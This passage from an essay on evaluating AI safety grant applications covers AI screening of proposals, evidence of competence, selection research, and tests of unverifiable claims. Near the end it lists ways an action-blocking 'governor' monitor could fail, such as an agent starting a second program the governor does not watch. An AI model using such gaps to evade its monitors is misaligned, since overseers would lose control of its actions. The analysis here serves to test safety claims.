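Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to look less at the proposal and more at the researcher, the team and their earlier work. This is sensible for established scientists, since a publication list takes years to build, but it would put newcomers at a serious disadvantage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue against it in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, saying that panels which stop trusting prose will rely on preliminary data and past delivery, which partly reflect who was funded before. They cite a 2018 study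 of Dutch researchers who scored just above or just below the cutoff for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied less often. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge the danger and want protection for early-career researchers, but someone outside academia might not qualify for it.

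Other remedies do less harm to newcomers. Moora suggests checking that an application's references exist before anyone reads it for substance. This takes a few minutes and catches careless use of a chatbot, although applicants can pass by running the same check first. It will not catch sincere applicants who have been persuaded by a chatbot that they have made a breakthrough. UKRI announced eight measures in September 2026, including a trial of desk rejection by its own staff and interviews for higher-risk awards. Interviews recover some of the lost information because applicants have to explain the plan without a finished text. They take time, so a funder can offer them only after an earlier cut.

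### Letting a language model do the screening

AI could help to sort applications, even if it also helps to increase their number. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has tried this for several years in its biomedical programme. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer, who work there, describe an algorithm that flags immature proposals for a human overseer to consider removing. In the 2025 round it flagged 122 of 714 applications, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two human reviewers checked those and rescued 46, more than a third, so rejecting every flagged proposal automatically would have been a mistake. They rejected the other 76, which left the specialists with only about 11% fewer proposals to read. The foundation trained the algorithm on past winners, so it may wrongly flag projects unlike any the foundation has funded before.

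In AI safety, Manifund built a tool, Manival, in a couple of weeks. A user chooses the criteria, such as the project leaders' expertise or the strength of the theory of change. For each criterion, one language model searches the web and returns a score with reasons. A second model combines these into an overall evaluation. Users can write their own criteria or try to imitate a particular grantmaker's judgement. Manifund expected Manival to be useful mainly for identifying projects worth a closer look, and did not suggest that donors defer to it.

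One Manival user looked up an applicant they knew and found a surprisingly low score. The tool had deducted points for a lack of information about the team's background, although plenty was available. If it can miss available information, it will presumably do worse with a newcomer whose best work is in a private folder, because a search for "expertise" can make a lack of web pages look like a lack of ability.

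The same user worried about adverse selection. Projects that better-informed funders have already turned down keep looking for money, so a donor who relies on a quick evaluation may see an unusually weak set of proposals. A member of the Manival team replied that users could add a criterion that searches for signs of this, such as an earlier funder declining to renew its grant. He also thought the problem was small compared with the shortage of good projects and active donors. The criterion would work for organisations with a public funding history, but not for first-time applicants, whose rejections are usually private.

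Research gives limited support for using language models as a first filter for proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared the models' scores with those of human panels. The models ranked proposals somewhat as the panels did, but their scores didn't match. The best method averaged several models, and its correlation with the panels was 56% as strong as the correlation between panels. If two panels correlated at 0.5, the models would correlate with them at only 0.28. Human agreement is often low too. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. The first paper nevertheless supports the way "la Caixa" uses AI, provided that humans make the final decision.

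Thorne and colleagues tested whether a language model could spot faults in proposals, which is closer to a screener's job. They took six real proposals written for a UK research council and planted faults in them, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or a missing explanation of the method. In some tests they changed the funder's call instead, so that the proposal no longer fitted it. They tested 42 kinds of fault in all. The model reviewed each altered version all at once, section by section, or as a "council" of five invented reviewers with different priorities.

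The reviews identified only 21% of the faults. The section-by-section method did best at 29%, and the elaborate council did no better than a single reading. The models detected mismatches with the call fairly well but detected unclear writing very poorly, probably because they filled in the gaps themselves. When the researchers removed key staff or weakened the evidence of technical skill, the reviews clearly identified the problem in only 75 of 889 tests. That result would most worry funders of newcomers, who need to judge competence above all.

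Scores also changed when the same review was repeated. With a single reading, only 14% of the variation in scores reflected differences between proposals, and the rest was noise between runs. The result for an applicant near the cut-off could therefore change from one run to the next, even with the same text. The section-by-section method raised the 14% to 50%. The experiment used six proposals from one university and a fairly small open model run on the researchers' own machines, so stronger models may well do better. But a funder would need to test its own system in the same way before relying on it.

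CRANE used AI to screen applications in a live competition. ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity* describes CRANE as an Oxford-led network with £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils. In its call for pilot projects, CRANE warned applicants that it might use AI in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would decide the final ranking. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before any human saw them, which left the panel only the other half to rank. Academics protested, and by 5 October CRANE had agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

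Most of the applicants might have lost anyway, since the £580,000 on offer would fund only 11 projects at the maximum size. But at "la Caixa", people checked every flag and reversed many of them, while CRANE skipped that check and removed a much larger share of its pool. Two weeks before the story broke, UKRI had chosen to start more cautiously in its own programmes, by running AI on old applications and comparing the results with people's decisions. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a similar project, with about £200,000 from UKRI, to test AI triage on funded and unfunded applications. These trials can show whether AI agrees with past panels, but not whether the panels were right.

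A funder can also check its screen, human or automatic, by reading a random sample of the rejected applications in full. In the original 800-application example, the 512 rejected applications include 8 fundable projects. A sample of 50 would contain fewer than one on average, so finding none would prove little. If the screen were losing half of all fundable projects, the same sample would contain three or four, and a careful reader would have a good chance of noticing them. A sample of 50 can therefore reveal a very bad screen, but it is too small to distinguish a good screen from a slightly better one.

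CRANE's reassessment could serve as an audit of its whole pool if the network publishes how many of the AI-rejected proposals it later funded. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no results.

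## Signs of competence when there is no prior work

An applicant who passes the first screening gets an hour or more of a reviewer's time instead of a few minutes. For the web developer, the reviewer should spend most of that hour assessing the person, because the plan to build a lie-detecting probe looks reasonable but a chatbot could have written it. Several kinds of evidence can partly replace the missing track record, and they differ in how easily an applicant can fake them and how long a funder needs to check them. The checking times below are rough estimates for a reviewer who knows the field.

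### Work the applicant has already done

A small pilot result with code is the closest substitute for past research. The web developer could spend a few weekends training a probe on one small model with 200 prompts, then publish everything. This would show that they can get the tools working and finish a project. However, a coding agent might do most of it in an afternoon, and even an honest pilot can mislead. For example, if nearly identical prompts appear in the training and test sets, the probe will score well without having learned much about lying. A reviewer can catch many such problems in two or three hours by running the code on new prompts and reading its commit history. A ten-minute call about why the applicant made a particular choice in the code is probably better evidence of who did the thinking.

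Sarah Constantin has evaluated applications for Astral Codex Ten's grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications*, she favours projects that demonstrate rare skills that are hard to fake, such as laboratory work or building something physical. Software and mathematics used to belong firmly in this group, but she thinks AI assistance has made them weaker evidence of an applicant's skill, even though the code may be just as useful as before. Good automated work still suggests good judgement about what to build, but she finds that harder to assess.

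When an applicant replicates a known paper, the reviewer can compare their results with the published ones. The web developer could repeat some of the 2025 experiments on deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Running another team's code proves little, so the applicant should rebuild the method from its description or try it on a different model. A reviewer can check the replication in an hour or two. A successful replication doesn't show that the applicant can choose a good question of their own. But an applicant who reports that they couldn't reproduce one figure, and documents what they tried, gives the funder unusually good evidence that they are honest about disappointing results.

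Public technical writing shows whether someone understands the subject, and a reviewer can read a few posts in half an hour. Recent posts may be largely machine-written, so older ones are safer evidence. Long exchanges with critics in the comments are also safer, because the applicant had to answer objections they hadn't chosen.

Constantin also gives weight to unpaid effort already spent. A capable person who has put months into a project has in effect bet on it, unlike someone who spent a minute asking for money in case they got it. An applicant can exaggerate the hours, but a reviewer can inspect dated drafts and files in a few minutes. The larger problem is that people also work hard on bad ideas, and someone persuaded by a chatbot that they have solved alignment may have given up their evenings for a year. Effort is good evidence of commitment, but a reviewer needs other evidence that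 the work is sound.

### Tests the funder can set

A paid work test makes the decision depend less on who was lucky enough to already have a pilot to show. The funder could give five finalists the same four-hour task, pay each $200, and spend an hour marking each answer. For the probe project, the funder could make all the lying prompts longer than the truthful ones, so that the probe actually detects length, and ask candidates to explain its suspiciously high accuracy. A candidate could get a friend or a language model to solve this. Since the grantee will probably use AI at work, it seems sensible to allow it in the test and then ask the candidate to defend the answer on a call.

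In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers on a scale they wrote beforehand. They might ask the web developer what result at the end of month four would make him or her abandon the project. "Nothing" would score 0, "low accuracy" might score 2, and full marks would go to someone who named a figure and a comparison, such as a probe that does no better than a simple count of words. Two interviewers could do this in 45 minutes. Candidates can rehearse, and some may read answers from a chatbot during a video call, so the interviewers need to ask follow-up questions that depend on what the candidate has just said.

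### What other people can vouch for

A former supervisor has seen the applicant work over months, including when something went wrong. Applicants choose their referees, and most referees are kind, so a general letter of praise is almost worthless. A 20-minute call with specific questions is better. The funder can ask how many people at the same stage the referee has supervised, where the applicant ranks among them, and what the applicant failed to finish. The funder should look up the contact details itself, in case the referee is invented. The web developer's old manager could vouch for their reliability and honesty, though not for their research.

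An applicant who has completed a selective programme has been chosen by someone else and has done supervised work. In AI safety the best-known example is MATS, where new researchers work with experienced mentors. Constantin thinks its graduates have produced a lot of good alignment research. She offers this as a reason to fund such programmes, but it is also some reason to trust an applicant who finished one. The organisers can confirm attendance by email, and the mentor can say how well the person did.

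Rejection from a selective programme or job is much weaker evidence. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 Q&A, a commenter argued that entry-level AI safety jobs were so competitive that failing to get one didn't show that a person would have done it badly. A fund manager largely agreed, and said he often saw extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programmes that would have accepted them a few years earlier.

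Credentials from another field are quick to verify. A physics doctorate shows that an applicant can finish a long research project, and five years in web development show that an applicant can write working software and keep a job. The funder still has to judge how much of this transfers to AI safety work.

### What personnel research has found

Psychologists have tested some of these methods on employees. They measure a method's validity, meaning the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined decades of this research. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their estimates with those in a widely cited summary from 1998:

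| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below | Chance that a top-half pick belongs in the top half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
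| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column is worked out from the 2022 estimates and again assumes bell curves. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

The estimates fell mainly because older summaries had made too large a statistical correction. Employers can measure performance only among people they hired, who usually differ from each other less than the applicants did. This makes a useful test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. The older summaries took the size of the adjustment from studies that had followed real applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had normally hired by some other method, and for those studies the adjustment was usually far too large.

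Oh, Le and Roth dispute this, arguing that studies of existing employees can also suffer from a narrowed range of people. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but say it would require an employer that hired no more than about a tenth of applicants and chose them by something that correlated above 0.70 with the test, which they find implausible for the average study. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they also support making a correction whenever the necessary information exists. Ones and Viswesvaran challenged the starting point of the 2022 analysis too, and Sackett's team answered them in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*. The dispute matters a great deal for mental ability tests, which were level with structured interviews on the old figures and are well below them on the new ones. A grantmaker mostly doesn't need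 to resolve it, because structured interviews do well and years of experience do badly on both sets of figures.

The new ranking favours methods that sample the work itself over measures of general traits. That supports asking the web developer about their own proposal, or giving them a faulty probe to examine, and it suggests that "five years as a web developer" should earn very few points. It also supports writing questions and a scoring scale in advance, since a casual chat has less than half the validity of a structured interview. However, Sackett and colleagues say the validity of structured interviews is best read as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, so a badly designed one may be no better than a casual chat.

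Grants differ from jobs in ways that probably weaken these results. An employee has a manager who sets tasks and notices when work stalls, while a lone grantee may have nobody. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when briefly observed, from typical performance over a long period. A four-hour test measures something close to maximum performance, but six months of unsupervised research depends heavily on typical performance. A former supervisor knows more about that than any interviewer, which is a good reason to call referees, although the 2022 analysis gives no validity figure for references.

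Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, and Sackett and colleagues cannot tell from the existing research whether structured interviews predict as well for inexperienced candidates. The studies also measured success by overall job performance. A funder hoping for one spectacular result among many failures cares about the extreme top of the range, and a correlation calculated across all employees may be a poor guide to that. The figures are reasonable grounds for choosing one assessment method over another, but a funder can't use them to work out the chance that a particular grant will succeed.

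### How evaluators weigh the signs

The Long-Term Future Fund has published three sets of cases close to its funding line. It blended and altered real applications to protect the applicants, so the people below are fictional, but the fund considered them representative. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund grouped cases by how much money it would need to raise over six months before it could afford them. That November, the Long-Term Future Fund described ten that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. These are the technical cases most relevant to newcomers:

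| Applicant | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 for four months | Affordable if the fund raised $1 million |
| Recent master's graduate in machine learning, working with a senior researcher | $75,000 for nine months | Affordable at $5 million |
| Computer science PhD graduate whose earlier training grant had no substantial results | $85,000 for a year | Affordable at $7.5 million |
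| Junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 for six months | Affordable at $10 million |
| Software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies | $50,000 for six months | Narrowly rejected |
| Researcher building lie detectors for language models, with two workshop papers and an earlier grant | $50,000 for nine months | Narrowly rejected |
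| Independent alignment researcher with several well-received posts | $130,000 for a year | Narrowly rejected |

This table is discouraging for the web developer, because someone with nearly the same topic, two papers and a "fairly successful" earlier grant narrowly missed getting $50,000. The software engineer had successfully changed careers before, helped to run a local effective altruism group and attended international conferences. Those are signs of commitment and adaptability, but none is a sample of research. Posts that readers liked were not enough to get $130,000, although they might have been enough for a smaller request.

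The computer science graduate ranked below the physics student, despite having a doctorate and previous support from the fund. Their projects and prices also differed, so the comparison is rough, but a disappointing result may well be worse for an applicant than having no result. The lower price clearly helped the physics student, because a $7,500 request needs a much lower chance of success to be worthwhile than an $85,000 one.

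A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund contains nine more cases but doesn't show which ones the fund accepted. All four technical AI projects came from people with published research. One of these applicants asked for only $6,000 to spend weekends turning parts of a language model into readable Python programs while keeping a full-time industry job. Nine altered profiles can't establish a trend, but they suggest that unpublished applicants were competing against people with much stronger evidence of competence.

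Linch Zhang, who helped to compile the August list, added a description of a typical borderline newcomer. This person is finishing or has just finished a degree at an Ivy League or similar university, has joined some reading groups or conferences, and seems above average but not exceptional. More dedication, relevant work or signs of exceptional talent would improve Zhang's view of them. Deceit, reckless independent action, or even rumours of sketchy behaviour would worsen it. The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and he thought the median applicant of this type would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. The fund's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023, so the same person could have been funded one year and refused the next on the same evidence.

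Zhang's example also includes a disagreement over references. A well-known researcher's mentee may ask for six to twelve months' pay for a project that the mentor is excited about but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The mentor knows the student and the topic better than they do, but mentors also tend to like projects that extend their own ideas. A careful funder would ask the mentor about the student's ability and ask someone else to assess the project.

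The fund's managers disagreed about independent research. In the 2020 session, one said it was hard to do great work alone and that he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others worried more about bad incentives in universities and other established organisations. The sceptical manager still saw a use for grants to promising but unpredictable people, whom employers avoid because firing people is painful. A few months of funded work would give them a portfolio.

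Constantin disagrees with some fellow evaluators about originality. They may object to a proposal to scale up an existing method because academics have already published on it. She replies that those academics may have moved on or may not want to do the work, while the applicant has shown what she calls gumption by finding an unusual source of money and being ready to work on the idea full time. This argument would help the web developer if the plan were to turn published deception probes into a tool that a company could use, but it is a weaker defence of a proposal to repeat published experiments without knowing that they exist.

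She is stricter about credentials. She suggests checking for a plausible professional profile to filter out careless and fraudulent applications quickly. Her rule of thumb is that almost all qualified applicants for research grants have a PhD and a research job or are students working towards one. The web developer would fail that check. But she also likes to give outsiders their first grant if they can show results. A funder could follow both principles by looking for a working pilot before rejecting anyone for lacking a degree.

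### Combining the signs

A funder can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a few good signs should raise an applicant's estimated chance of success. Success here means finishing a piece of research that others find useful. The calculation starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past applicants who succeeded. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears among applicants who go on to succeed than among those who don't.

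Suppose 1,000 newcomers apply and 100 of them would succeed if funded, a base rate of 10%. Of those 100, 40 submit a good pilot, as do 90 of the other 900. These rates of 40% and 10% give a likelihood ratio of 4. Of the 130 applicants with a good pilot, 40 would succeed, or 31%. Suppose also that former supervisors strongly recommend 24 of those 40 and 18 of the 90 who would fail. These rates of 60% and 20% give a likelihood ratio of 3. Of the 42 applicants with both signs, 24 would succeed, or 57%.

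The same sum is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each ratio multiplies them:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{12}{9}, \qquad \frac{12}{12 + 9} \approx 57\%$$

Multiplying by 3 is correct only if, among applicants with a pilot, the reference is still three times as common for future successes as for the others. A referee who runs a local AI safety group and saw the applicant present the pilot there might recommend them mainly because of it. Among applicants with a pilot, such a referee might recommend 24 of the 40 future successes and 45 of the 90 others. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the reference would raise the applicant's chance of success only from 31% to 35%.

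Signs from one social circle often overlap. A MATS certificate, a reference from the MATS mentor and a blog post the mentor shared may all rest largely on one person's opinion. The web developer's old manager knows nothing about language models and has never heard of the pilot, but could add more information than another member of the same circle.

The ratio for a pilot also depends on how hard it is to make one. Suppose coding agents let 60 of the 100 future successes and 270 of the other 900 applicants submit a convincing pilot. The ratio then falls from 4 to 2, and an applicant with a pilot has an 18% chance of success instead of 31%. Funders who judge pilots by their experience from a few years ago may now give them too much weight.

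In the original example, 870 applicants have no pilot, and 60 of them (7%) would succeed. That rate is only a little below the base rate, and a funder that required a pilot would turn away 60 of the 100 applicants who would succeed.

### Prestige, networks and people nobody knows

Applicants who already have advantages can show many of these signs more easily. Running a pilot takes free evenings and sometimes money for computing, and working unpaid for months takes savings. To get a reference from a respected researcher, an applicant needs to have met one. An applicant with a famous university on their CV may get the benefit of the doubt at every stage, and a rumour can ruin the chances of an applicant who never hears it and so can't respond.

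Early success may then lead to more success. The clearest evidence is the Dutch study that Trattner and LaRosa cite, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018). It compared applicants just above and just below a grant cutoff, where luck largely decided who won. Later, 26% of the narrow winners obtained a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near-winners. Over eight years, the winners collected about €180,000 more on average from four large grant schemes, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% versus 19%).

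Narrow winners applied for the mid-career grant more often than near-winners, 59% against 40%, but that doesn't fully explain why they won it more often. Among applicants, the success rates work out at about 44% and 25%. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off, so the first grant had not made the winners measurably more productive. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier win, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

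Comparisons at other funders have mostly found a smaller gap near the cut-off, and more of it comes from differences in who applies again. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applicants who narrowly missed a grant received $0.29 million less per person in NIH funding over the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the next five. Even so, an AI safety funder should be careful about treating another funder's grant as proof of ability. If the earlier decision was close, that grant may reflect little more than good luck. The funder should probably also tell rejected newcomers when they came close, because otherwise they may give up.

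Hiding applicants' names is an obvious remedy, and the EA Grants staff did it when they scored written applications. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports a large NIH experiment in which new reviewers scored 1,200 old applications from Black and white scientists with and without identifying details. When the details were visible, white applicants scored slightly better than Black applicants whose proposals had originally received similar scores. Redaction roughly halved this gap by lowering the white applicants' scores, while the Black applicants' scores stayed the same. The main planned test did not reach statistical significance, so the result is suggestive at best.

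If a similar pattern held for reputation, hiding names would reduce the advantage of well-known applicants without raising anyone else's score, which could still help a newcomer competing for limited money. Removing identifying details from finished applications is also slow. The NIH team spent two to eight hours redacting each application and another two to four checking it, and reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group 22% of the time. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* suggests this was because scientists work on recognisable niche topics and cite their own papers. A newcomer's lack of papers to cite may reveal their status just as clearly.

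Hiding names also removes the evidence this section has discussed. A reviewer who doesn't know who the applicant is can't call a former supervisor. One compromise is to hide names for the first reading only. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) studied a computer science conference that revealed authors' names after reviewers had submitted their first reviews, then let reviewers revise them. Reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews, and the changes had almost no relation to the prestige of the authors' institutions. A grantmaker could likewise score the idea first, then read about the applicant and record any change with a reason. Asking applicants to put personal details on a separate page would avoid most of the redaction work.

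The choice of test also affects fairness. In the US data that Sackett and colleagues summarise, the average gap between Black and white candidates is 0.67 standard deviations on work sample tests and 0.23 on structured interviews. Structured interviews also predict performance at least as well as work sample tests, so a funder that can use only one of the two has good reason to choose the interview.

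Constantin gives bonus points to applicants she already knows and respects, though she accepts that funders should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid becoming a clique. She says that wanting to fund one's friends is bias, but that knowing a person is trustworthy is very strong evidence compared with anything in a stranger's application. She is right that ignoring such evidence would make the forecasts worse. Someone who has worked beside an applicant for a year has probably seen how they handle a failed experiment, which application forms don't reliably reveal.

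This evidence exists for only some applicants. Suppose an evaluator puts a former colleague's chance of success at 40% and a stranger's at the base rate of 10%. Both estimates may be fair, but the colleague will always rank higher. If evaluators mostly know people from a few universities and cities, strangers from elsewhere will keep losing out. The funder can only change this by finding out more about the strangers. If a paid test and a structured interview were as informative as the pilot and the reference in the earlier example, a stranger who did well in both would rise from 10% to 57% and overtake the colleague. This would cost the funder about $200 and take a few hours.

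## Claims that cannot be checked

A good interview can convince a funder that the web developer knows how to train a probe, but it can't settle the proposal's central claim about models that no company has built yet. Such a claim is unverifiable, meaning the funder can't confirm or refute it before deciding without spending more time or money than a grant of that size justifies.

Claims can be unverifiable for several reasons, and a remedy for one is often useless for another. An expert can help with a difficult proof, for instance, but not with a sentence that has no definite meaning. These invented examples show the five reasons that matter most in AI safety:

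| Why the funder can't check the claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It concerns systems that don't exist yet | "The probe will detect lying in models far more capable than today's" |
| Checking costs more than the grant | "This change to training makes the largest models less deceptive", from an applicant who wants $30,000, when one training run costs $500,000 |
| Only a few experts could judge it | A 60-page argument that uses a specialised branch of geometry to predict what a network will learn |
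| The applicant withholds the details | "Our new test measures dangerous abilities, but we can't describe it" |
| It is too vague to be wrong | "The framework promotes coherence between human and machine values" |

### Matching the response to the reason

When a claim concerns future systems, the funder can ask for a test on current ones and then estimate how well the result would apply to later ones. The web developer could test the probe on three sizes of the same model. If accuracy fell from 95% to 85% to 70% as the models grew, the claim about more capable models would look doubtful. Steady accuracy would support the claim but not prove it.

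The funder can also work out how much of the grant's value depends on the untestable part. Suppose a probe that works only on current models is worth $100,000, and one that also works on future models is worth $600,000. The funder gives the probe a 30% chance of working now and, if it does, a 10% chance of still working later. In dollars, the expected value is

$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 100{,}000 + 0.1 \times 600{,}000) = 45{,}000$$

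which is more than the $30,000 grant. If a probe for current models were worth nothing in itself, the expected value would be only $18,000 and the funder should refuse.

If the full test costs too much, a smaller one may still be worth funding. Suppose the claim about training has a 10% chance of being true, and the project is worth $200,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The project's expected value is then $20,000, so the funder would turn down a request for $30,000. A trial on a very small model would cost $2,000, and true claims would pass it 80% of the time and false ones 20%. About 26% of such claims would pass, and 31% of those would be true, so a project that passed would have an expected value of about $62,000. After subtracting the $30,000 grant and averaging over passes and failures, the trial is worth $8,200 to the funder, which justifies paying $2,000 for it but not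 $10,000. The 80% and 20% are guesses, and some behaviour appears only in large models.

If only a few experts could judge a claim, the funder needs an hour or two from one of them, and adding generalist reviewers won't help. Open Philanthropy, for example, sent theoretical papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to outside researchers. Experts can answer a narrow question much faster. Checking whether the third lemma is true and new may take an afternoon, while judging whether the research is promising could take weeks and mostly reflect the expert's taste. The applicant can help by working through a small numerical example that any mathematics graduate could follow.

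Applicants should rewrite vague claims before the funder spends money on experts or experiments. The funder can ask the applicant what result would persuade them they were wrong. "Promotes coherence between human and machine values" might become "a model trained this way obeys fewer harmful requests than the same model trained normally, and refuses no more harmless ones". Anyone with access to both models could test that. Very short application forms encourage vagueness, so it seems fair to give every otherwise promising applicant one chance to rewrite. If no result could count against the new version, the funder should reject the proposal.

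### Withheld details and the Epoch AI benchmark

When a proposal depends on secret details, someone whom both the applicant and the funder trust should read them. The best-documented example in AI safety involves an established organisation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress, received $200,000 through Manifund in January 2025 for a "Pilot for New Benchmark", according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Manifund's regrantors, made the grant.

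The grant's public page on Manifund, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, contains only a few sentences about the project. The money would pay for access to AI models, people to label data, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries. The page doesn't describe the tasks, and the budget is confidential. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund. He wrote that the description was sparser than Manifund would prefer, but that Epoch didn't want another team to publish the idea first. Manifund could ask for more information in private. Aschenbrenner had discussed the project with the team and reviewed the budget, so one person outside Epoch had inspected at least part of the plan.

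Manifund's own staff later criticised the grant in public. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, objected on four grounds, while describing the whole review as "low-confidence, hot takes":

- The lack of information made it harder for other funders to discover and support the project.
- The sum was large for a single regrantor. Richardson would have been happier if several had contributed, because each would have been another expert who thought the project worth funding.
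- Epoch already had substantial funding from others, though not for this project, which might mean that its leaders and earlier funders considered the project less valuable than its other work.
- A good benchmark can speed up AI progress, because companies can use its tasks as a training signal. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to all of it except a held-out set. Richardson couldn't tell who would own the new one.

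The second and third objections would apply to an open project too. The fourth is the most serious, and Epoch could probably have answered much of it without giving anything useful to a competitor. An applicant can say who will own a benchmark, who will see the answers and whether an AI company is paying, while keeping every question secret. A funder should ask for a separate reason for each thing the applicant withholds.

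Applicants sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. If a benchmark's questions leak, developers can train on them and the scores lose their meaning. A study of dangerous biology may contain instructions that nobody should publish, and a researcher who finds a security hole should give the developer time to fix it. Fear of being scooped can justify a delay of some months, but it is a poor reason to hide a safety method from the funder altogether, since AI companies would have to see the method before they could use it.

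The inspector could be someone on the funder's staff, the regrantor, or an outside specialist who has no competing project and signs a confidentiality agreement. For a benchmark, half an hour of screen-sharing might be enough to look at ten questions and the scores of two current models. The inspector could then write a public paragraph saying what they saw, what they couldn't judge, and whether they had a conflict of interest. An applicant worried about credit can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the code was published, though this won't stop a rival from publishing first.

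The funder and applicant should also agree on when the secrecy will end. Aschenbrenner expected the Epoch pilot to be ready perhaps in spring and the full benchmark in summer. Almost two years after the grant, the public page had no update, so donors could not tell from it whether the benchmark had come out. Epoch's earlier work gave Manifund some reason to accept so little information, but an unknown applicant who asks for the same treatment offers no record or plan to assess.

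### Taking apart a "guarantee of alignment"

Suppose an unaffiliated applicant requests $40,000 to develop "an architecture that mathematically guarantees alignment". The proposal includes 20 pages of equations and describes a "governor", a program that examines each action before an AI agent takes it and blocks the harmful ones. The claim is partly about future systems and partly too vague to check. A generalist may feel unqualified to reject it, but a few questions can break it into parts that people can check.

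The first is what the theorem says. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the best-known statement of this approach, defines a guarantee by three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must or must not happen, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within that world model. If the proposal lacks any of these, it has no guarantee yet.

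Pressed for all three, the applicant might produce the following. Let *s* be the state of the world, *a* an action and *H* the set of harmful states. A function *f* predicts the next state, and the governor allows an action only if the predicted state is outside *H*. The theorem is

$$\text{if } s_0 \notin H \text{ and every } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) \notin H, \text{ then } s_t \notin H \text{ for all } t$$

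The proof is that the system starts in a safe state and each allowed action leads to another safe state. It is correct and nearly trivial, so the assumptions needed to apply it to a real agent matter more.

| Assumption | How it could fail in practice |
| --- | --- |
| *f* always predicts correctly | A harmless-looking script deletes files when it runs |
| *H* contains every harmful outcome | *H* includes deleted files but not leaked passwords |
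| Every action goes through the governor | The agent starts a second program that the governor doesn't watch |
| A safe action is always available | Every option causes harm, including doing nothing |

Next, the funder asks for the smallest setting in which the theorem makes a prediction. For example, a coding agent could tidy a simulated folder of 20 files, five of which it must never delete. The theorem predicts that the agent will delete none of the five, however many tasks it performs.

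The test should also compare the governor with a simpler method, and an obvious choice is the operating system's ordinary read-only setting. The applicant should run the agent without any protection too, because if it never deletes a protected file anyway, the test can't show that the governor does anything. The test should count how many tasks the agent finishes, because a governor that blocked everything would satisfy the theorem. Suppose the unprotected agent deletes protected files in 400 of 10,000 tasks, and both the read-only setting and the governor reduce this to zero. If the agent finishes 95% of its tasks with the read-only setting and 70% with the governor, the governor is worse than the read-only setting.

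Finally, the applicant has to say in advance what would refute the claim. A single deleted file would be enough to refute "guarantees", but the applicant could reply that *f* had made a wrong prediction, so the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. That reply would be logically sound, but it would mean that no experiment could refute the theorem. The applicant should therefore agree beforehand that any deletion counts against the architecture, whichever assumption failed. Even a clean result wouldn't prove a guarantee. With no failures in 10,000 independent tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), even on tasks of the same kind.

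A competent programmer with a coding agent could probably build this test in a day or two. The claim being tested has narrowed from "guarantees alignment" to "protects five files from one agent, provided the governor can predict what commands will do". If the applicant has a good idea for extending this protection to a setting where ordinary permissions fail, the funder could judge a small grant for that work on its merits.

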